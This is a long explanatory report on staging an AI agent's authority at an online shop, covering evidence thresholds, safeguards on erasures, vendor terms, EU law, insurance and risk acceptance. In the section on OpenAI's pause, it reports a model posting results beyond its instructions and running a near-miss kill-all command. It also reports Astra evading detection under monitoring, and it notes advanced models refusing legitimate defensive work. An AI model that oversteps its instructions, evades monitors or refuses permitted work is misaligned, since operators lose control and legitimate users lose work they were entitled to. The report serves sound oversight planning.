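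Extending the agent's authority to all customers tests the staff as much as the agent, because someone who comfortably reviews five live changes before the courier arrives may not manage 48. The agent also starts to depend on its own earlier work. If it wrongly merges two orders on Monday, it may rely on the merged order on Tuesday and replace a correct address with a wrong one.

In the last stage, the shop can find out whether its approver stays attentive when her decisions have permanent effects and nearly every request is sound.

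### Why a clean record does not carry upward

If an agent with a read-only login tries to delete something, it gets an error message. A month without deletions therefore does not show that the agent behaved well, and the shop needs to look at what the agent tried to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prioritizing incidents in which a guardrail triggered or a human reviewer denied an action. In the lower stages, these incidents are some of the best evidence of how the agent would use more authority.

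Even a month without a refused call is weak evidence that the agent can safely be given another tool, because an agent tends to use the tools it has. Once the shop adds the erasure tool, the agent might deal with a duplicate account by erasing it, which it could not do during that month.

The shop could also start with a short time limit on each task and extend it separately from the permissions. An agent that behaves well for ten minutes may meet more obstacles over ten hours and try more ways around them.

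### The rule of three

How many harmless actions are enough? Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. The probability that *n* actions in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

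*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for interpreting reports of zero complications in samples of more than 30 patients.

For the shop, the rule gives these figures:

| Clean record | At 50 changes a day | At 2 erasures a day | Upper bound on the harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
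| 150 | 3 days | 75 days | 1 in 50 |
| 300 | 6 days | 150 days | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 60 days | About 4 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 600 days | About 41 years | 1 in 10,000 |

The upper bound can be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the rule's use in drug regulation, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

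The rule depends on four assumptions, all of which can fail at the shop.

If a shop's agent corrects 200 addresses from one supplier's spreadsheet, the corrections aren't independent, so the shop learns little more about the agent's reliability than it would have from the first ten.

**Future actions resemble past ones.** Sixty quiet days in spring do not include the December rush.

**The 3/*n* bound assumes that someone notices every harmful action.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If the shop's reviewer catches only half of the harmful changes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If she catches 13.6%, like the paid testers in Anthropic's study, 3,000 apparently clean changes show only that the rate of harmful changes is below about 1 in 136.

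The shop does not keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 changes has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-change test once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A restart is fair if the shop has repaired something.

The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes one harmful change in 3,000, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of passing. An agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000 to pass four times out of five. The shop could decide in advance to tolerate one harmful change, but it would then need about 4,740 changes, or 95 days, to support the same claim.

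The shop doesn't need to establish the final error rate before every small step. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose rolling out a new system so that the risk stays acceptable while safe operation builds the case for a larger rollout. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), this method calculates a cautious lower bound on the probability of getting through a limited future period without a failure.

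Widening access in stages helps because a record that justifies one day of limited authority is far too short to justify a year of full authority. A cruder calculation shows the difference. If the shop initially treats every harmful rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after *n* harmless actions the probability that the next *m* are also harmless is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 harmless proposals, that probability is 98% for the five changes of the first canary day, 75% for the 100 changes of the whole canary stage, and under 2% for a full year of 18,250 changes.

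### Why trials cannot clear the erasures

Sixty days of clean work would include 2,880 corrections and merges but only 120 erasures, so the overall bound of 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects the corrections and merges. For erasures alone, the bound is 3/120, or 1 in 40, which would still allow about 18 wrong erasures a year.

Waiting four years for 3,000 erasures would not solve the problem, because the vendor would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Even a proven error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a wrong erasure about every 16 months.

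A company with 1,000 such agents would reach 3,000 erasures in two days. But if the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the company would lose about three customers' records during the trial, and a fault common to all the agents could destroy far more before anyone noticed.

The shop could run 3,000 erasures on the test copy in an afternoon. The bound from the rule of three would then hold only for the mix of cases the tester invented, which may be easier or harder than the requests customers send. These runs can find faults but cannot replace a record from real requests.

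Rare irreversible actions therefore need a safeguard that works even if the agent is wrong. The shop uses the 48-hour hold with a recorded check, and backup copies that the agent cannot delete. It can test this safeguard far faster than it can test the agent, because it can plant as many wrong erasures as it likes. If the check catches 17 in 20 wrong erasures, about 3 a year would get through even at the ceiling of 18 a year. The shop might be able to reverse those from the backup copies if the customers complain in time.

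### The joint guidance on gradual deployment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call this approach progressive deployment. It is meant to limit risk until operators and users understand what the agent does badly. The agencies recommend increasing the agent's access and autonomy in phases and, where necessary, using sandboxes or restricted programming interfaces to limit its actions. They also recommend evaluating the agent continuously to determine when to widen its scope and when to take authority back.

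An operator can increase an agent's access without increasing its autonomy, or the reverse. The shop's agent could have access to every customer's orders but need approval for each change, or it could have access to a tenth of the orders and change them without approval. If the shop increased both in the same week and errors rose, it would have trouble finding the cause.

The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a trust score that falls when it acts anomalously. Both could help set the conditions for moving an agent back a stage. The agencies say agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and they leave designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval. It seems sensible to let software move an agent down a stage immediately, but to require a named person to decide when it moves up.

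The guidance doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for each step. That is understandable in advice for both small firms and defence departments, but if an operator writes "expand when performance is satisfactory" in its plan, any level of performance could be said to meet that condition.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company moved back a stage in widening access, then forward again. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and given some staff limited, monitored access to it. The model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also came across a public project's instructions and published the results there. OpenAI quickly closed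 the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and went on to use it in their own work, so even a limited trial had an effect that the company could not reverse.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions.
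- It gave users a better view of long sessions and more control over them.

Unlike a policy engine that checks each call separately, the monitor can detect a harmful combination of individually acceptable steps as they happen. It can then pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of settings in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low severity. It published no counts. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine it was using, but it timed out. An operator should grade a near miss like this by what it would have done on a production server, where it could have stopped the business.

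OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The replays may also make the new safeguards look more effective than they are, since OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents.

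OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because the alternative is to delay releases for fuller testing. But the main claim seems right, since the evaluations missed these failures and the company found them through limited use.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restricted access again by pausing research-cluster work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. After a serious incident, an operator with several agents could also pause them and decide separately whether each can resume, starting with those that only read data.

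### Releasing a model and granting it authority

In September 2026, OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra to its customers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to give Daybreak Blue users access later. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as access to general models with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work.

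Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly but did not open that advanced work to everyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it monitors all external use of the model that involves tools. In November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in a similar way. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers got it first, with wider access planned for the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all customers in the same programme.

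A developer that stages a release decides who may use which of a model's capabilities, mainly to keep dangerous ones from people who would misuse them, while an operator that stages authority decides what one agent may do to the operator's systems. The shop could have bought access to Astra in September and would still have had good reason to start it on the test copy, because OpenAI's testers had learned nothing about whether the model could tell apart two customers named Anna Berg.

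A developer can collect evidence from many customers, so it may notice a rare fault long before any one operator does, but it does not know how each operator has set up its agent. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the long-running model, which it ran on its own systems. Most operators did not develop the model they use and cannot retrain it if it fails a stage, but they can restrict it, add a control or choose another model.

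### How staging fails

In December, with two employees ill, the shop's manager lets the agent correct addresses for all customers "until the new year". By March, nobody remembers that this was temporary. The agent has moved up a stage without meeting any condition, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the harder it becomes to argue for removing the permission. The shop can prevent this by making every increase in authority expire on a set date unless someone renews it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend logging changes in privileges and auditing them regularly.

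Staff will also face pressure to skip a stage. After 290 harmless proposals, the employee who checks them is bored and the manager wants the promised savings. Vendors face similar pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, but OpenAI still delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The shop can make skipping harder by writing down the conditions for moving up before the first stage begins and having someone other than the launch manager sign off on each move.

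A model update can invalidate much of the earlier evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how much a safe record is worth after conditions change. They criticise the common practice of keeping all the old evidence or discarding all of it. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

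That ratio is specific to their example, and each additional piece of winter evidence adds less than the one before. Their calculation also assumes that the car's software doesn't change, and they leave software updates to future work. A shop whose vendor has replaced the model has even less basis for a figure of 90%. It would be safer to rerun the test copy stage and then repeat the proposals stage, which takes six days.

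An update can also change how well the monitor works. OpenAI found that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, and that it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But its reasoning is also harder to monitor, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such tests, and that the model breaks safety restrictions less often overall. An operator who sees fewer alarms after an update can use planted cases to find out whether the agent has improved or the monitor has become less effective. Monitors that rely on tool calls alone should be less affected than those that read the model's reasoning.

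The first users may differ from later ones. If the shop fills its canary group with employees and loyal customers, it will get clear emails from people with one account each. A random choice is better, but choosing customer numbers at random would separate many customers who share a name. If one Anna Berg were in the 10% group, there would be a 90% chance that the other was outside it. The agent could then change only one of the two accounts, so the controls would block some of the mix-ups the shop most needs to learn about. The shop could draw surnames at random instead, which would keep most customers with the same name together, though accounts with misspelled surnames would still be left out.

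### The cost of waiting

Checking 50 proposals a day takes an employee two and a half hours, which costs the shop $75 in labour. After six days, at a cost of $450, the shop can show that fewer than 1 in 100 proposals are harmful. After another 54 days, at a further cost of $4,050, it can show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are.

The first $450 is easy to justify because 300 proposals would almost certainly reveal whether the agent was much worse than expected, with 1 harmful change in 50. Without the trial, such an agent would make about one harmful change a day, at an average cost of roughly $1,060. The remaining $4,050 is harder to justify for changes that usually cost $60 to fix. The shop would do better to move to the canary stage after the two short proposal stages and keep collecting evidence as the agent works. Stages two to four together take 32 days and cost about $2,400 in checking.

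Delay can also increase risk, since an operator that keeps a patching agent in a trial for two months may leave known flaws open for that long. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders of computer systems have met high refusal rates from advanced models, as developers try to keep the same abilities from attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

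The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would stop the shop's agent at an early stage. It could probably answer questions about stock, but not handle customers' names and addresses, which are sensitive. The same guidance also describes increasing access over time and recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records, which would be unnecessary if no agent could delete them. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and, until standards mature, to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. The most workable reading is that low-risk tasks are the default and the operator has to justify each exception.

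The shop can make that case for reversible changes with a few weeks of evidence and a working undo. Its case for erasures is much weaker. A person has to spend 15 minutes checking each erasure anyway, so letting the agent carry it out afterwards saves perhaps a minute of typing each time, or two minutes a day. The shop could stay at the fifth stage permanently, with the agent proposing erasures and an employee performing them, and lose almost nothing. A company with 1,000 such agents would save about 33 hours of work a day by going further, and would have to weigh that against the records it might lose.

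## Who carries the risk that remains

The online shop will sometimes erase the wrong customer's record, whether the agent performs erasures or only proposes them. The customer will complain to the shop first, though the shop may later recover some of the cost from a vendor or an insurer.

### Sorting the risks by who can act on them

It is easier to identify who can act on each risk before an incident than to settle blame afterward, because most incidents have several causes. At PocketOS, the model acted on a guess, Railway's interface deleted the volume immediately, and Crane had left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

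| Risk that remains at the shop | Who can act on it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks an account when it should ask a person | Model vendor | Retrain the model |
| A software fault lets some calls skip the policy engine | Tool vendor | Repair the fault and warn customers |
| The agent's login opens records it does not need | The shop | Narrow the login |
| A rule treats a matching email address as proof of identity | The shop | Rewrite the rule |
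| Nobody answers an alarm on a Saturday | The shop | Arrange cover, or let software stop the agent |
| A backup turns out to be unreadable | The shop | Test restoring it every month |
| A customer loses the proof of purchase she needs for a repair | The shop | Tell her, rebuild the record and compensate her |

In the first two rows, the shop can only limit the damage until the vendor acts, or change vendors.

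The shop keeps the risks in the other five rows whatever it buys. A vendor cannot narrow the login's access without knowing which records the job requires, and only the shop's staff know that customers often write from a different address. The shop could pay a security firm to answer weekend alarms, but it would have to give the firm the authority to stop the agent and some way to tell a suspicious erasure from a normal one. Backup storage is easy to rent, but someone at the shop still has to keep it out of the agent's reach and test it. The shop also remains responsible to the customer, who bought from it and has probably never heard of its vendors.

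NVIDIA divides an agent into the model, the harness (the program that turns the model into an agent) and the runtime, which determines what the agent may do. It assigns a responsibility to each layer and argues that a harness designed to be modified is a poor place for a security guarantee. Similar reasoning applies to the shop's policy engine. The shop writes the rules, so the vendor can promise that the engine will enforce them but can hardly guarantee the rules themselves.

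### What vendors promise in their terms

Shared responsibility is one of NVIDIA's five principles for safer agent systems. Asianet Newsable reports that it applies to AI laboratories, enterprises and infrastructure providers. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* also calls trustworthy AI a shared responsibility and asks developers to check that models meet the requirements of their industry and use. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss when something fails.

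OpenShell's licence largely leaves the remaining risk with the operator. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, NVIDIA releases the software under the open-source Apache licence. Under that licence's usual terms, users receive the software without a warranty, decide for themselves whether it suits their purpose, and generally cannot claim damages from its developers. If OpenShell failed to block a call and the shop lost its database, the shop would probably recover nothing from NVIDIA. The licence allows companies to sell a warranty separately, so an operator that wants one can look for a paid version.

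Paying customers of the model vendors get only a little more. OpenAI does not guarantee business customers that its services will meet their requirements or that it will correct defects, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, disputes go to binding arbitration and a customer can recover at most what it paid in the previous twelve months. An AI model wrote the summary and nobody checked it, so a customer should read the clause itself.

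According to ConductAtlas's *Limitation of Liability Cap*, Anthropic's commercial terms have the same twelve-month cap, and neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. Lost data is the harm the shop fears most. ConductAtlas counts similar caps on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so changing vendors may not help.

Suppose the shop pays its model vendor $400 a month. A liability cap of twelve months' payments would be $4,800, less than 1% of the half-million-dollar loss that a faulty correction could cause in December. If most of that loss counts as lost profit, the shop might recover nothing.

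The terms also place duties on customers. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make people who build a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, "solely responsible" for its content, its configuration and the actions they enable. According to a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement, a business customer is also responsible for everything its affiliates do under the agreement, so a parent company that shares its account with a subsidiary is responsible for the subsidiary's mistakes. ConductAtlas summarises a change dated 30 September 2026 under which people who deploy OpenAI's autonomous agents must give clear instructions, set limits and monitor what the agents do, and are liable for the transactions the agents make. If that summary is accurate, most of the operator's work is a contractual duty.

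An employee who runs an agent from a personal account is subject to the vendor's consumer terms. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude warranties for "services, outputs, and actions", according to ConductAtlas (2026), so the exclusion covers what an agent does as well as what it writes. Loyal Agents, a comparison of AI vendors' terms, reports a liability cap for consumer Gemini of $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater.

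Vendors have a good reason for these caps. The shop can expect to lose about $5,300 a year to harmful changes, more than the $4,800 it pays for the model, so a vendor that covered all these losses would have to more than double its price. The vendor would also have to charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones.

A company with 1,000 agents may be able to negotiate a higher cap. The shop probably can't, but it can look for narrower promises, for example that the policy engine will refuse every call without a permit, and that the vendor will announce model updates in advance and report known defects within a few days. Early warning of a defect may be worth more to the shop than a bigger refund, because the shop could suspend the agent before it did any damage.

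### Duties and liability in EU law

Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties for operators apply to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, and high-risk uses include ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and managing the safety of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules therefore apply to an agent that ranks job applicants even if it has read-only access, but normally not to an agent that could wipe an online shop's whole database.

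Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or market them under their own names, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system. Article 26 covers deployers. They have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
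- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if it may pose a risk
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months

Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

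The shop could accidentally bring itself under these rules by asking its order-database agent to evaluate warehouse workers' performance, which would be a high-risk use. Under Article 25, an operator that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can also become its provider and take on much heavier duties, even though another company built the model.

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not give Anna Berg a right to compensation for a lost record. Data protection law is more useful to her and already applies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction of personal data is a data breach. If the regulation covers the shop, the shop must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm to people is unlikely. These rules apply whether an agent, a script or an employee deleted the record. People who suffer damage from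 a violation of the regulation can claim compensation.

The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers cannot contract out of this liability, so a twelve-month liability cap in a contract would not protect them. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

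The directive will not help the shop recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim against its maker. The shop's order database is business data, so its loss is not covered.

A company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, but courts have yet to decide whether connecting an agent to new tools or rewriting its instructions counts as a substantial modification. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but it is unclear whether that covers a free tool from a company that sells the hardware to go with it. In 2025, the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have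 made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove negligence. Negligence claims now depend largely on each country's own law.

Few courts have ruled on AI agents, and one of the closest decisions concerns a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly indicated that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from the chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay the customer about C$812.

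The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only supplied information, whereas an agent takes actions. A court might take a different view of an operator that had tested its agent, limited its access and still suffered a very unlikely failure. But an operator would be unwise to rely on blaming the agent as a defence.

### Guidance on who must answer for an agent

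The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that organisations define in their policies who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk, and that they clearly assign responsibility for errors. They warn that governance designed for people does not always transfer well to agents. For example, the threat of discipline makes employees more careful to follow rules but has no similar effect on agents, so a person has to be accountable for what an agent does.

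The agencies also aim their design advice mainly at developers, and their advice on deployment and operation, including permissions, isolation, monitoring and human approval, at vendors and operators. This split matches the table of the shop's risks fairly well. The agencies say little about how a vendor and an operator should divide the work, so the two need to settle that in their contract.

Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. This framework is separate from the one by Khoo and colleagues. The authority wants organisations to allocate responsibilities internally and with their vendors.

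The voluntary Singapore framework states that humans are accountable, and it also calls for checkpoints where a person must approve an action and for checks that this oversight still works. Without those checks, the accountable person could be an employee who routinely approves actions without reviewing them and takes the blame when something goes wrong.

The DTA (2026), which advises the Australian government on digital services, has published similar guidance for government agencies. The DTA relies on human oversight to maintain accountability for outcomes, and expects authorised staff to be able to watch an agent in real time, adjust what it does and shut it down. By that standard, the shop could not name a manager as the responsible person if she had no login for stopping the agent.

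### Whether insurance covers the loss

Some insurers exclude losses from AI, and others sell cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation, arising out of generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add it, so an operator has to check its policy now and at every renewal.

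A general liability policy would probably not pay for a database that an agent deleted, because the standard wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property. Cyber insurance is a closer match, but policies differ on whether they cover accidents, such as an agent deleting a table with a valid login, as well as attacks. There are also specialist products, such as Munich Re's aiSure, which pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level.

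Insurers have reason to be cautious. A warehouse fire usually affects one policyholder, but a faulty update to a popular model could cause thousands of claims in the same week.

The shop should insure against the half-million-dollar loss if it can find cover, and pay for the $60 parcels itself. At one such loss in 100 years, the average cost is $5,000 a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its expenses and profit. Paying the higher price can still make sense for a loss that might close the business. The shop should ask in writing whether the policy covers an agent acting within its permissions, whether it pays for restoring data, and which controls it requires. If the policy requires tested backups and the shop hasn't tested them, the insurer may refuse to pay.

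### Accepting the risk on the record

Whatever risk the shop cannot remove, transfer or insure, it carries. A risk acceptance makes that a decision somebody has taken. The shop can prepare one in six steps:

1. State the risk as an event, including who gets hurt. "AI error" is too vague to estimate.
2. Estimate how often it will happen and what it will cost, with a range and the largest plausible loss.
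3. Compare the agent with other ways of doing the work.
4. Find an owner who has the authority to refuse the risk and stop the agent. A vendor cannot fill this role, and neither should an employee whose bonus depends on the launch.
5. Set an expiry date and list the events that reopen the decision sooner.
6. Sign it before the agent gets the access, and have software withdraw the access when the acceptance expires.

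The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise including a component only if the owner fully understands and accepts its risks. Nobody fully understands how an AI model will behave, so the record of accepted risks should also state what the owner does not know.

The following acceptance is for erasures at the shop. The names and figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent proposes erasing the wrong customer's record, and the employee who checks the proposal agrees. After 48 hours the record and its backup copies are gone. |
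| Estimate | About 1 wrong erasure a year, costing the shop about $300 |
| Uncertainty | Possibly as many as 11 a year, or $3,300. The evidence is 120 trial proposals without a known error, and a test in which staff caught 17 of 20 planted errors. |
| Largest plausible loss | $20,000, if a customer needed the record for a legal dispute |
| Alternative: people only | An employee finds the account and erases it. This takes 18 minutes a day more, and nobody has measured her error rate. |
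| Alternative: a script | Suitable when the customer logs in and submits a form. The shop will offer this from January. |
| Alternative: more autonomy | The agent carries out each erasure after approval. This saves 2 minutes a day. Rejected. |
| Decision | Accepted, provided that an employee performs every erasure and the agent has no permission to erase |
| Owner | Karin Lund, owner of the shop |
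| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027. The agent then stops proposing erasures unless she renews the acceptance. |
| Reopen early if | A wrong erasure becomes permanent; staff catch fewer than 15 of the last 20 planted errors; the vendor replaces the model; requests exceed five a day; or the insurer adds an AI exclusion. |

The estimate assumes that 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, or about seven a year. A checker who catches 85% of those would miss about one a year.

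The upper figure is much higher because a poor checker affects the estimate twice. Because only 20 errors were planted, her true catch rate could be as low as about 62%. She would then let more errors through. She would also have missed some during the trial, so 120 apparently clean proposals would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 25. At that error rate, the agent would make 29 wrong proposals a year, and 11 would get past her.

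Without the agent, the work would take 18 more minutes a day, which would cost the shop about $3,300 a year. On the pessimistic estimate, the shop roughly breaks even by using the agent, even if an employee working alone would never confuse two customers. Accepting the risk therefore seems reasonable.

A larger company will have many of these records. Khoo and colleagues suggest simple forms or checklists that developers fill in and a central team validates and audits. Central review also shows the company its total exposure, since 50 managers may each accept a small risk that depends on the same model.

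A signed acceptance could be used against managers in court, because it proves that they knew about the risk. It could also help them in a dispute about reasonable care, by proving that they estimated the risk, considered alternatives and set limits. An operator without any record would have to explain why nobody had thought about an obvious danger.

### The dispute over allocation

Vendors can argue that operators should carry most of the remaining risk because operators decide what an agent can access. A model vendor cannot know whether a delete command will reach a test copy or the only copy of a company's records. If vendors had to pay for every loss, they might keep their agents out of all production systems, including those of careful customers.

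The operators' best reply is that the vendor is in a better position to find the model's faults and is the only one that can fix them. A vendor whose liability is capped at a few thousand dollars also has less reason to fix a rare fault or warn about it.

A list of known failures for each model version would be much more useful to an operator than the general warnings in a prospectus. Vendors could answer that they do disclose the risks, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about a third of its 261-page share prospectus to what could go wrong. But companies write prospectuses for investors, and general warnings would not help the shop predict that the agent will confuse two customers who share a name.

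According to the same article, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, sees AI safety as an infrastructure problem that calls for better engineering, not government mandates. Better engineering would reduce the number of losses, but someone would still have to pay for the rest.

Outsiders have the strongest claim to protection, since they never agreed to the risk. Anna Berg cannot limit what the agent's login can access or read its logs, and she has no contract with the model vendor. Services Australia had not chosen to use the agent that broke into its Medicare portal.

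Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that agents shift the work of checking onto users, often after it is too late to intervene. They examined 63 public papers, technical documents and governance sources. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but a means of recovery was clear in only 2, and a way for people to challenge an action was clear in only 1. The sample is not representative, and companies may have unpublished procedures, but affected people can't use procedures they don't know about.

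The fairest arrangement is probably for the operator to compensate Anna Berg first and then claim from any vendor whose product was defective, so that she doesn't have to work out which of four companies caused her loss. This fails if the operator goes bankrupt or if liability caps block its claim. Caps are hardest to defend when a vendor knew about a fault and did not warn its customers, because the operator then had no chance to protect itself or anyone else. An operator that knowingly gave an agent far more access than its job required has a much weaker case for recovering the money from a vendor.

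The shop can give its customers a way to object without waiting for the law to require one. When an erasure enters the 48-hour hold, the shop could email the address on the account it is about to erase, with a reference number and a person to contact. If the agent has picked the wrong Anna Berg, she will learn of it while the shop can still cancel the erasure.
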